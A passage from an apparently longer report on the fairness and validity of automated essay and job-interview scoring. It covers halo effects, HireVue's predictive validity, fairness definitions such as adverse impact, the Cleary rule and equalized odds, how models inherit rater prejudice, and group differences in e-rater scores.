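The evidence on his prediction about halo effects is more mixed. A halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences scores that should be separate, so a pupil with good grammar also gets credit for good ideas. The models at first seemed to show more of it than trained raters. But when Sunkavalli compared models and raters on the same essays, no model showed a stronger effect than the more halo-prone of the two raters. Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

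The audit is limited by its Brazilian human scores, which came from practice websites rather than a trained panel. It also required the models to answer briefly without reasoning first, and they might do better if allowed to reason.

Halo can also occur inside the model. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined 25 small open models as they scored English tests from Taiwan. The researchers worked out which shift in a model's internal numbers separated good essays from copies with a deliberate flaw, such as damaged grammar, and then applied that shift while the model scored a damaged essay. If the model judged grammar separately, the grammar shift should have restored the score much better than the vocabulary shift. Its advantage was about 2% of the effect, and the researchers detected no advantage in any of the ten comparisons reliable enough to test.

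This held even for the seven models that agreed best with raters. So a model's separate scores for grammar and vocabulary may reflect one general impression. The experiment used few essays and small models without the further training that commercial scorers receive, so its results may not apply to the systems that schools buy.

### Predicting what happens later

Agreement with raters measures how closely a program's score matches another opinion of the same performance. A stronger test compares the score with a later outcome that the raters did not decide, such as a pupil's course results or an employee's sales. A program that had only learned the raters' habits could match their scores closely, but it would predict sales only to the extent that those habits correlate with sales.

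Employers usually know the job performance only of people they hired, most of whom interviewed well. Without the weaker applicants, the correlation between interview scores and job performance shrinks. When supervisors judge performance, they may also have the same prejudices as the raters.

Liff, Mondragon and colleagues ran this test on HireVue's interview scores in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Four of the five researchers worked for HireVue. The team built models for 15 competencies meant to apply across many jobs and trained them on ratings from 30 people, with at least two people rating each answer.

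The researchers then compared the models' scores with job performance for 1,124 people at five employers. A call center used customer satisfaction surveys. A manufacturer used a supervisor's rating of each maintenance worker, on a three-point scale, after three months. The table sets the main results, all correlations, beside figures that Liff and colleagues cite from earlier research on interviews scored by people:

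| Comparison | Automated scores | Interviews scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| Two scorers | 0.66 (model and raters) | 0.44 (separate interviews) to 0.74 (same panel) |
| The same person, interviewed twice | 0.72, about 43 days apart | 0.26 to 0.30, a year apart |
| Score and job performance | 0.24 | 0.32 (structured interviews) |

The retest figure is good, though stability is much easier to achieve over six weeks than over a year. The figure also cannot show what the score measures, since a habit of giving long answers would last six weeks too.

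The difference between correlations of 0.24 and 0.32 is smaller in practice than it may look. If an employer keeps the higher-scoring half of applicants, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people kept would be in the better half of performers at a correlation of 0.24, and about 60 at 0.32. With worthless scores, it would be 50. Neither correlation is strong enough to predict one applicant's performance well, but either could be useful across thousands of hires.

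With a sample of 1,124 people, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.30. The 0.32 comes from a review of 105 results. Neither figure has the usual corrections for missing low scorers and unreliable performance ratings, so both probably understate the real relationship. The call center study tested existing employees, so it is a weaker test of whether scores predict later performance.

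The larger gap is that no one rated the same 1,124 people's interviews by hand, so we can't tell whether the machine did worse than people would have or whether performance in those jobs is hard to predict from an interview. A comparison of machine and recruiter predictions at Monash University addresses that question more directly. For now, the HireVue results suggest that automated scores predict job performance, though perhaps somewhat less well than a well-run structured interview. The results come from the seller, so independent researchers should repeat the study.

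### Is hirability one quality?

Hirability may not be a single quality. A rater who says she would hire someone may be responding to warmth, clear speech, relevant experience or a guess about what the job involves. The raters of the MIT practice interviews had no job description, and in the ChaLearn videos the hirability score added little information beyond the raters' impressions of personality. If hirability is a mixture that changes with the rater and the job, it is hard to see what evidence could show that a score measures it.

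HireVue scores competencies separately, which makes the raters' task clearer, but scores for two different competencies still correlated at 0.58 on average. Liff and colleagues compare this with the correlation of 0.66 between the model and raters on the same competency, and conclude that the scores are at least partly distinct.

That comparison favors the model, because the model and the raters scored the same recorded answer, whereas scores for two competencies come from different answers. The retest is a fairer comparison. Scores for the same competency from two different interviews correlated at 0.72, not far above 0.58. Communication was the least distinct competency. The model's communication scores correlated at 0.74 with those for other competencies, more strongly than with raters' communication scores.

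One likely reason is that the researchers first trained the underlying language model to predict ratings of communication, then used its output to score all 15 competencies. Every score therefore started from features tuned to communication, so an applicant who explains herself clearly probably scores higher on teamwork and dependability as well.

The scores people give for different qualities in an interview also tend to overlap. Liff and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which interviewers' ratings of different qualities within one interview were more alike than ratings of the same quality in two interviews. A machine, though, can build this overlap into every interview it scores.

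A more practical defense is that employers need to predict job performance, and a score that mixes several qualities can do that well. I would accept this defense for an overall score that an employer has checked against performance in the job it is filling. The defense doesn't justify using the score for a different job, where the useful mixture may be different, or rejecting an applicant for poor teamwork when the teamwork score may mostly reflect how clearly she speaks.

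## Score gaps, measurement bias and adverse impact

If a teamwork score mostly reflects how clearly an applicant speaks, people who learned English as adults will probably score lower than native speakers. Someone who calls that score biased could mean that the two groups' averages differ, that the score understates the adult learners' teamwork, or that employers hire fewer of them. Each claim has its own formula, and any one can be true while the other two are false.

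### Three definitions

A score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, in units of the spread of scores:

score gap = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

If two groups average 50 and 47 on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap is 0.3 standard deviations. This gap may reflect a real difference between the groups. As Booth and colleagues point out, a measure of height is not biased just because it shows that men are taller than women on average.

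Measurement bias compares only people of equal ability:

bias at ability t = E(score | ability t, group 1) − E(score | ability t, group 2)

E(score | ability t, group 1) is the average score of people in group 1 who have ability t. If equally good team workers average 50 in one group and 47 in the other, the bias at that level of ability is 3 points. The bias can be larger at some levels than at others, for example if a machine gives scores that are too low only to a group's strongest writers.

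Adverse impact concerns decisions, and the usual measure compares the shares of each group that an employer selects:

selection-rate ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Under the four-fifths rule in the American Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law is close to dropping its guidelines on adverse impact.

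### Each one without the others

Take the same test, with a standard deviation of 10 points and scores that follow a bell curve. (All the numbers are invented.)

Suppose first that the groups average 50 and 47 because their abilities really differ by that much, and that the pass mark is 37. About 90% of the first group and 84% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.93. There is a score gap, but no measurement bias and no adverse impact.

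Now suppose that the second group has a higher average ability, 53, but the machine takes 3 points off each member's score because of their accent. Both groups then average 50 and pass at the same rate, so comparing only averages and pass rates would not reveal the penalty.

Adverse impact can also occur without a gap in average scores or measurement bias. Suppose both groups average 50 on an unbiased test, but real ability varies more in the first group, so its scores have a standard deviation of 12, compared with 9 in the second. With a pass mark of 60, about 20% of the first group and 13% of the second pass. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.66, which breaks the four-fifths rule.

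### One gap, four cut-offs

The selection-rate ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Here the groups again average 50 and 47, with a standard deviation of 10 in each:

| Cut-off | First group passing | Second group passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2 | 90% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 47.5 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| 58.4 | 20% | 13% | 0.63 |
| 66.4 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |

The second row uses a cut-off that 60% of the first group exceeds. If scores follow a bell curve, this cut-off is 0.25 standard deviations below that group's average. The second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations below the first group's, which puts the cut-off 0.05 above the second group's average, and 48% of that group exceeds it.

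The scoring is the same in every row. The same software could satisfy the four-fifths rule for an employer filling hundreds of call center jobs and break it for a firm with three vacancies. A vendor's assurance that its scores comply with the rule therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the cut-off.

The ratio of pass rates can make a low cut-off look fairer than it is. In the first row, 10% of the first group and 16% of the second fail, so the second group fails about 1.6 times as often. For a test that pupils must pass to graduate, failure rates matter more than the ratio of pass rates.

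### Stand-ins for ability

Anyone can calculate a score gap or a selection-rate ratio from the scores and the cut-off. Measurement bias is harder to establish because nobody can see a person's true ability, so researchers use a stand-in, such as human ratings, another test or later success. The choice can decide the verdict. Suppose that a machine's essay scores show a gap of 0.30 in favor of the first group, and that researchers have three stand-ins for the same pupils:

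| Stand-in | Gap on the stand-in | What the machine appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of the essays | 0.30 | Treats both groups alike |
| A multiple-choice grammar test | 0.10 | Underrates the second group |
| Grades in later courses | 0.45 | Overrates the second group |

Human ratings, a grammar test and later grades are not neutral standards for checking automated scores. The raters may share a prejudice, the grammar test leaves out much of what makes an essay good, and later grades also depend on teaching and on whether a pupil has a job after school.

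Booth and colleagues' experiment with 511 college students shows the effect in real data. At least three trained raters judged each student's mock interview, and the researchers trained a model on the average ratings. Selecting the top 10% for hirability by the raters' scores took 10% of the women and 10% of the men, a ratio of 1.0, while selecting by the model's scores took 11% of the women and 8% of the men, a ratio of 0.70. If the ratings are accurate, the model disadvantages men. If the women later turned out to be better employees by the same margin, the model would be right and the raters would have underrated the women.

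The result is fragile, as selection rates in small samples usually are. The top 10% was only about 51 people, roughly 36 women and 15 men. Replacing two of the women with men would have raised the ratio above 0.80.

The model's scores also covered a narrower range than the ratings, about 3 to 6 across all the qualities it predicted, compared with 1 to 7. When scores are closer together, the same difference in points is a larger gap in standard deviations. This does harm when an employer takes the top tenth, because a few points then separate more people.

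Makers of conventional tests often use the total score as a stand-in for ability. They count a question as unbiased if people with the same total are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this method to the late 1970s. The method is good at finding a single biased question, but if every question is slightly unfair to the same group, the totals are unfair too and the method doesn't detect the bias.

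### Three measures for essay and speech scores

Checks for bias in automated scores usually use the human rating as a stand-in for true ability. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) sets out three measures of fairness, which *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) describes as standard for essays. All three start from the machine's error on each answer, S − H, where S is the machine's score and H is the human rating.

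- Overall score accuracy compares the squared errors, (S − H)², between groups. It detects a machine that is less accurate for one group, whichever direction its mistakes take.
- Overall score difference compares the errors themselves, so it detects a machine that is consistently harsher or more generous than raters towards a group.
- Conditional score difference compares the errors of people who received the same human rating. It comes closest to the definition of measurement bias, with the rating in place of ability.

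Loukina and colleagues calculate each measure as the share of the variation in errors that group membership explains, so 0% is ideal. They tried the measures on 1,128 people who had taken an English speaking test scored from 1 to 4. The speakers had six native languages, with 188 people for each. To see how the measures behave, the researchers first invented four scorers whose faults they knew:

| Invented scorer | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
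|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's score with a little random noise | None detected | 1.2% | None detected |
| Rater's score with more noise | 0.3% | 5.8% | None detected |
| Random scores | 2.0% | 18.9% | None detected |
| Predicts only from the speaker's home country and test country | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The first three scorers get no information about anyone's native language, and all three fail on overall difference. The last one doesn't use the answer and gives people roughly the average score for their country, so it has almost no overall difference. Random scores pass on conditional difference, so a scorer can treat groups equally by that measure and still be useless.

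The noisy scorers fail because noise pulls predictions towards the middle of the scale. Raters had given the top score to 41% of German speakers' answers, and those scores could only go down. With the noisier scorer, the German speakers' average fell from 3.35 to 3.16, while the average for Japanese speakers, which had been the lowest, rose. The differences disappeared when the researchers compared sets of answers with the same mix of human scores in each group. Such a scorer needs to be more accurate at the ends of the scale, and looking for a problem specific to German accents would not help.

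Two of the measures gave opposite results for a real speech-scoring engine. Relative to human ratings, the engine's scores were 0.11 of a point lower for German speakers than for Spanish speakers overall, but 0.16 higher when comparing people with the same human rating. Loukina and colleagues consider a difference between people with the same human rating unacceptable in a high-stakes international test, and they interpret this one as the engine over-scoring German speakers.

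There is another possible explanation, because the ratings are noisy too. Two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.66. A German speaker with a 3 comes from a group that averages 3.35, so the rating is more likely to be an unlucky one. With reliability r, the best estimate of a person's real level is

group average + r × (rating − group average)

For a rating of 3, this gives 3.12 for a German speaker and 2.97 for a Spanish speaker, whose group averages 2.92. An engine that measured real ability perfectly would give the German speaker 0.15 more, almost exactly the difference observed. The same estimate is −0.11 for Chinese speakers, −0.10 for Korean speakers and −0.21 for Japanese speakers, and the observed differences were −0.10, −0.11 and −0.33. This rough calculation suggests that much of the apparent bias could come from the stand-in, though it leaves part of the difference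 for Japanese speakers unexplained.

### The Cleary rule

When the stand-in is later success, researchers usually turn the comparison round. Instead of asking whether equally able people get equal scores, they ask whether people with equal scores do equally well afterwards. T. Anne Cleary, who worked at ETS, proposed this rule in the 1960s for tests that predict college grades:

E(later result | score s, group 1) = E(later result | score s, group 2), for every score s

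An admissions office fits one line that predicts grades from test scores. If a group's grades are consistently above or below that line, the test is biased for that group. Cleary thought "unfair" was the best word for cases where the prediction was too low. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, she compared scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

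That result does not show that equally able Black and white students get different SAT scores. Suppose that two groups average 50 and 47 on a test with a reliability of 0.5 and no measurement bias, so that equally able people get the same scores on average in either group. Under the formula above, someone who scores 60 has an estimated real level of 55 in the first group and 53.5 in the second. A single prediction line for both groups will therefore overpredict for the second.

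Cleary's rule also assumes that the later result used to check a score is itself unbiased. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that discussions of test fairness assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" of success. If an interview score reflects the same prejudices as the supervisors' ratings used to check it, it would therefore pass the rule.

### Why the criteria conflict

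A test can satisfy several of these criteria at once when groups do equally well on the outcome. When they do not, some of the criteria exclude one another. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and that 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would do it well. The test passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones, whichever group they belong to:

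| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| All who pass | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those passing who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, which Plasencia-Calaña and others call equalized odds. But an applicant who passes is much more likely to be qualified if they come from the first group, so an employer who noticed would have a reason to distrust passes from the second.

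To make a pass mean the same in both groups, while still passing 16 suitable people from the second group, the test must let through only 4 of that group's unsuitable applicants. Then 5% of unsuitable applicants pass in one group and 20% in the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that forces this, here in hiring terms:

unsuitable who pass = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × h

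The left side is the share of unsuitable applicants who pass, p is the share of all applicants who are suitable, v is the share of passing applicants who are suitable, and h is the share of suitable applicants who pass. When v and h are both 0.8, the left side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second. If v and h are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of unsuitable applicants who pass must also differ.

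A third criterion is equal selection rates. A perfect test would pass the 50 suitable people in the first group and the 20 in the second, a ratio of 0.40. Passing 50 from the second group as well would mean passing at least 30 unsuitable people. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a rule of equal selection rates excludes the perfect test when groups differ on the outcome.

Chouldechova wrote about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk, and the software's maker replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar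 result for scores without a cut-off. Their proof applies to human judges as well as software, and the only exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal rates of the outcome.

Testing researchers had met the same problem decades earlier. In 1971 Richard Darlington showed how large a gap between groups each fairness rule allows. Suppose that group membership correlates with later success at 0.2 and test scores correlate with success at 0.5. Cleary's rule then requires group membership to correlate with test scores at 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The rule that equally successful people should score equally, whatever their group, requires a correlation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The less accurate the test, the further apart these two requirements are. Thorndike's criterion, that each group's share of places should match its share of successes, falls between them at 0.2. Darlington warned that such a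 compromise "may end up satisfying nobody." By the end of the 1970s this line of research had largely stopped without an agreed definition of fairness.

Mathematics cannot determine which criterion to use, but it matters who bears each mistake. Equal error rates protect suitable applicants from being turned away more often because of their group. Giving a pass the same meaning for every group mainly protects the employer, but it also protects successful applicants from suspicion. This comparison assumes that the figures of 50 and 20 are correct. If they came from prejudiced supervisors and the true figures were 50 and 45, most of the conflict between the criteria would disappear, and the main problem would be the supervisors' prejudice.

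### A language test for a warehouse job

Suppose an automated test of spoken English measures English accurately. Native speakers average 50, other applicants average 40, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. A warehouse uses the test to hire packers, who rarely need to talk, and sets the cut-off at 50. Half of the native speakers pass and 16% of the others do, so the ratio of the pass rates is 0.32.

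The test measures English without bias, despite the large score gap. Suppose half of each group would pack well and English makes no difference to packing. The same score is then a badly biased measure of fitness for this job, because equally good packers differ by 10 points depending on their native language.

The usual checks on prediction would miss this. English scores do not predict packing, so the regression line that Cleary's rule examines is flat and identical for both groups. Half of the people hired from each group pack well, so the warehouse's records look fair. The harm is to people it did not hire. Of every 100 good packers in each group, 50 native speakers pass but only 16 non-native speakers do. This fits the psychologist Robert Guion's 1966 definition of unfair discrimination, in which people equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it.

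The warehouse also cannot defend itself by saying that fairness criteria conflict, because the groups pack equally well. Hiring applicants at random would satisfy all the criteria and produce equally good packers.

Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike held that fairness depends on how people use the scores. Thorndike's view fits the warehouse better, since the test works as designed. If packers need enough English to follow safety instructions, a cut-off of 30 might be justified. At that cut-off, 98% of native speakers and 84% of non-native speakers would pass, a ratio of 0.86, though the test and the score gap would be unchanged.

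## Whether a model repeats its raters' prejudice

The warehouse's test measured English accurately, and the unfairness came from how the employer used it. A score can also be unfair because the model learned from unfair ratings. The usual argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. Raters share a prejudice against a group.
2. The recorded performance reveals who belongs to that group.
3. Training rewards the model for matching the raters.
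4. Developers check the model against the same raters, so the check cannot expose the fault.
5. So the model repeats the prejudice in every performance it scores.

The second and third premises can each be partly true, so a model may repeat only part of its raters' prejudice. A short derivation gives the share of the raters' penalty that reaches the model's scores.

### From the raters' penalty to the model's

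Suppose that raters mark English learners' essays too low. Each rating is then

rating = quality + b × group + noise

Here "group" is 1 for an English learner and 0 for anyone else, b is the penalty (a negative number), and noise is the raters' random error, which averages zero. The model gets neither the quality nor the group. It gets the essay's features, x, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average rating of essays with those features:

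E(rating | x) = E(quality | x) + b × P(group | x)

The noise drops out because it averages zero. The group label is 1 for English learners and 0 for everyone else, so its average over essays with features x is P(group | x), the probability that such an essay comes from an English learner.

If the features identify every English learner, the probability that an essay's writer is an English learner is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, so the model applies the raters' full penalty to them. If the features are unrelated to whether the writer is an English learner, the probability is the same for every essay, so everyone loses the same amount and the penalty creates no gap.

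In most cases the model passes on part of the raters' penalty. Suppose raters take half a point off English learners' essays. Suppose also that the average probability that the writer is an English learner, given what the model measures, is 0.8 for English learners' essays and 0.2 for the others. The model then takes an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of a point off English learners' essays and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 off the others, so English learners are left 0.3 of a point worse off. The others lose something because some of them write like English learners.

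In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) prove a general form of this result and test it on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20. The researchers raised the men's scores and lowered the women's, then trained a model to predict the altered scores from a numerical summary of each application's text. To measure the model's bias, they made a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar signs of gender, and compared the model's scores for the two versions.

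The estimated probability that the applicant was a man differed by 0.91 between the two versions, so the formula predicts that 91% of the added gap will appear in the model's scores. The measured bias broadly followed that prediction. When the researchers added a 5-point gap between men and women, a policy of admitting the top fifth by the model's scores admitted almost no women.

Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, had already tried the two extremes on 24,000 computer-generated résumés, taking points off the scores of one gender. They measured how far the men's and women's predicted scores diverged, where 0 means that the two sets of scores are distributed identically:

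| Scores used in training | Information besides qualifications | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Gender | Near 0 |
| Penalized | Gender | 0.452 |
| Penalized | Face photograph | 0.171 |
| Penalized | None | Near 0 |

The software that processed the photographs had been trained to tell individuals apart, not to detect gender. The result in the last row is cleaner than it would be in practice, because the researchers generated the qualifications without regard to gender, while real résumés and essays usually reveal something about it.

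Both experiments and the formula apply a penalty that doesn't depend on how good the person is. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) instead models a hiring manager or committee that marks some of a group's good résumés as bad. The penalty then falls only on the group's strong applicants, and P(group | x) becomes the probability, given x, that an applicant belongs to the group and is good. A model trained on such ratings would do the most harm to the group's best members.

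### Whether the raters share a prejudice

With several raters, b is the average of their penalties, so the model learns a prejudice only if those penalties don't cancel out. If half of a panel takes 0.4 of a point off a group's scores and the other half adds 0.4, b is zero.

Quinn's experiment suggests that raters with a specific rubric may have little prejudice for a model to repeat. This answers the concern well for a state essay test with anchor responses and qualifying sets, but less well for interviews, where raters see and hear the person.

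To look for prejudice shared by interview raters, Leong, Roohr and colleagues at ETS (*To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, 2019) used 1,887 recorded answers from 254 people in a simulated hiring round for an entry-level office job. Five raters scored every answer. Two other people coded each applicant for nine things that should not affect the score, including race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and the wall behind them. The researchers trained programs to predict from these nine codes alone whether an answer had scored above or below the middle.

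The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Random guessing scored 0.53, and always answering "above" scored 0.68. One of the better programs, a large collection of decision trees, scored 0.74, and a neural network that used the recordings themselves scored 0.73. Taken at face value, these results mean that knowing what an applicant looked and sounded like was as useful as analyzing the answer.

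The result is weaker than it looks because the same people appeared in both training and testing. Each person answered eight questions, and the researchers divided up the answers without keeping each person's together. Nine codes may be enough to identify one person among 254, in which case a program could recognize someone who usually did well. The results fit that explanation. A general prejudice against unattractive or older people would look like a formula that adds up a weight for each trait, but such a formula reached only 0.57. The programs that did well can all pick out particular combinations of traits.

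Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the programs on new people or show that the traits caused the scores, so the first premise remains unproven for these raters. To settle it for a particular panel, a developer would have to run a version of Quinn's experiment on them.

### Whether the performance gives the group away

A model can repeat its raters' prejudice even if, as developers often reply, it never receives anyone's race, sex or first language. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that a harmless phrase appears in 60% of the first group's essays and 10% of the second's. An essay with the phrase then has an 86% chance of coming from the first group, and an essay without it has a 31% chance. If raters take half a point off the first group's essays, whether or not they contain the phrase, a model that considers only this phrase will score essays that contain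 it about 0.27 of a point lower than essays that don't. The formula gives this gap as 0.5 × (0.86 − 0.31).

Removing explicit signs of gender helps only partly. When Isley and colleagues gave a program text summaries of a man's and a woman's application, it could tell which was the man's 99.6% of the time. After they replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs with neutral wording, it was still right 81.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With features that admissions officers had chosen as relevant, such as grades in particular courses, it was right 61.7% of the time. A model that used only those features passed on almost none of the added bias.

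A master's application, with its essays, résumé and letters of recommendation, reveals far more about the applicant than a one-page essay on whether schools should ban phones. The premise that a model can detect a person's group from the material is therefore strong for accent in a voice recording and first language in an essay, but weaker for gender in a short essay.

The same reasoning can work in an applicant's favor. The people who rated the ChaLearn videos preferred attractive faces. A transcript probably reveals almost nothing about looks, so a model given only the transcript would lose nearly all of that preference, even if it was trained on ratings from people who had watched the videos. A model trained on prejudiced ratings can thus be fairer than the people who supplied them. A field experiment in hiring at Monash University is a counterexample to the argument's conclusion.

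### Whether training copies the penalty faithfully

The formula describes the best possible predictor. Real models train on limited data and predict scores closer to the middle, so they might copy a prejudice only weakly. The ETS study has some evidence of this, since the neural network's predictions had almost no relation to any of the nine codes (kappa was at most 0.04). But kappa is meant for two scorers using the same scale, so it is a crude way to compare a yes-or-no prediction with, say, five categories of race. Adding the nine codes to the network raised its F1 from 0.73 to 0.77, which suggests that the ratings depended on something the network had missed, whether prejudice or the identity of the applicant.

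Errors of this kind can also widen the gap between groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) calls this bias amplification and measures it as the gap in the model's scores minus the gap in its training scores. Suppose raters give high scores to 40% of native speakers and 25% of English learners, while the model gives them to 42% and 20%. The gap grows from 15 points to 22, an amplification of 7. This tends to happen when the training set contains few English learners, because the model then learns what a good answer looks like mostly from native speakers and can score their phrasing as if it were understanding.

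Booth and colleagues found larger gaps between women and men in their model's scores than in its raters' scores for all seven qualities they measured in mock interviews. Women led men on hirability by 0.11 standard deviations in the ratings and by 0.37 in the model's scores. The model's scores had a narrower range, which by itself would roughly double a gap measured in standard deviations. But the gap for extraversion grew from 0.09 to 0.49, so the narrower range cannot fully explain the increase.

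Part of the rest may come from the first term of the formula, E(quality | x), which can favor one group even when the ratings are fair. Suppose women and men do equally well overall, but women do better on what the features measure and men do better on something the features miss. The model will then tend to give women higher scores.

Isley and colleagues trained a model on admissions scores to which they had added no advantage for either sex. It scored the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, with a margin of error of 0.56, although the officers' scores showed no significant gender difference once the researchers accounted for the applicants' qualifications. The model was probably using gender as a proxy for something relevant that the text summaries left out.

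They suggest that this could also explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool could have done so merely because its data omitted qualifications that differ between men and women, although most people blamed prejudice in Amazon's past hiring.

A gap between groups in a model's scores does not prove that its raters were prejudiced, because the model can score groups differently from its raters. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes an essay scorer that, without group labels, scored several groups higher than the raters had. White students were among the most overrated. When the researchers added the labels, the scores of disadvantaged groups rose the most.

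### Whether the usual checks would notice

The fourth premise has the best direct evidence. For *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018), Amorim, Cançado and Veloso collected 1,840 essays by Brazilian high school students, each scored by one rater who also wrote a comment to justify the score. They treated a rating as suspect if its comment had an unusual amount of subjective language, such as "absolutely" or "with regret". They then trained five kinds of model with and without the suspect ratings.

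They tested the models twice, first against ordinary ratings and then against 50 essays to which three expert linguists, instructed to be impartial, had given similar scores. These are the results for the best model, a small neural network:

| Training set | QWK with ordinary ratings | QWK with impartial experts |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| Most suspect 30% removed | 0.386 | 0.571 |

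The other four models showed the same pattern. A developer who had only the ordinary ratings would have concluded that cleaning the training data made the model worse, and would have kept the version that agreed less with the experts. The test used only fifty essays, and "biased" here means subjective, not prejudiced against a particular group. But the same reasoning applies to prejudice against a group, because in both cases the test data has the same fault as the training data.

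Fairness checks can also miss raters' prejudice when they rely on the same raters' judgments. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a company that uses its own performance reviews both to train a résumé scorer and to check it.

The main weakness of the premise is that developers can use other checks. They can change the apparent group in a performance and score it again, as Isley and colleagues did, or compare scores with a later result that the raters did not decide. The first method requires no ratings, but it detects only the effects of what the tester thinks to change. After the researchers made the names and pronouns neutral, swapping them could not affect the score, so the model was certain to pass. The remaining text still revealed gender four times out of five, and a model trained on prejudiced scores could have used that information.

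### When the model had no raters for the task

A large language model that scores from a rubric is not trained on local raters' scores, so the argument's first premise must instead be that the model picked up a prejudice in its general training. The third premise no longer holds, because no one rewarded the model for matching essay raters. Any prejudice it has could be larger or smaller than theirs, or directed at a different group.

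Language models that haven't been trained on a scoring task differ from raters in what they reward. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared the scores of 18 such models with human scores. Essay length correlated with the human scores at 0.73 but with the typical model's at only 0.42. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher than raters did and the longest fifth 0.78 lower. The models may largely avoid a rater bias toward length, or they may underrate long essays that really are better. Comparing the two sets of scores can't settle which explanation is right, but it does reveal the difference, which would not have shown up with a model trained on the raters' scores.

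In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a rubric and three sample essays and had it score essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native speaker. It gave a gender for only 8% of the essays and was right about 92% of those. It gave a language background for nearly all the essays and was right 82% of the time.

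About 90% of the writers were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been right more often than the model's 82%. The model did better than that strategy on only one of the six essay topics, the one with by far the most non-native writers.

Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's scores for non-native writers were further from the human scores when it had correctly identified them as non-native. This could mean that the model marks people differently once their English reveals their background, or that the essays easiest to identify as non-native are unusual and hard to score for other reasons. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not change the signs of a writer's first language while keeping the rest of the essay the same.

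Some systems fall between the two kinds because developers take a language model and train it further on a few hundred ratings. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested one trained on 480 rated essays. It scored 12,100 TOEFL essays by native speakers of 11 languages, and ETS had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the system gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. Gayed concludes that the makeup of the 480 essays does not explain this gap, which would suggest that it came from the original language model.

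But the bands are wide, with the medium one running from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. The high band contained 61% of the German speakers' essays and 17% of the Japanese speakers'. A medium essay by a German speaker is therefore more likely to be near the top of the band than one by a Japanese speaker, and even a fair scorer would give it a higher score on average. Researchers would need the exact scores to find out how much of the difference is bias, but the public collection contains only the bands.

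## Group differences in essay scores

Researchers usually look for group differences by having a machine and human raters score the same essays, then comparing the two average scores for each group. ETS did much of the early work of this kind on its own scoring engine, e-rater.

### E-rater and memorized paragraphs

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater with human raters by gender, ethnicity and country. In a 2014 summary for the GRE, Bridgeman and colleagues report that e-rater and the human raters gave most groups almost identical average scores. The main exception was test-takers from mainland China, who got much higher scores from e-rater. *A few more e-rater notes*, a test-preparation blog post by TOEFL Resources, puts the difference at 0.60 standard deviations (more than half a point) on one of the GRE essays and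 0.25 on the TOEFL.

The GRE result puzzled the researchers because it did not appear in other Asian countries, or even in Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China. On the TOEFL, e-rater also tended to inflate the scores of test takers from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site.

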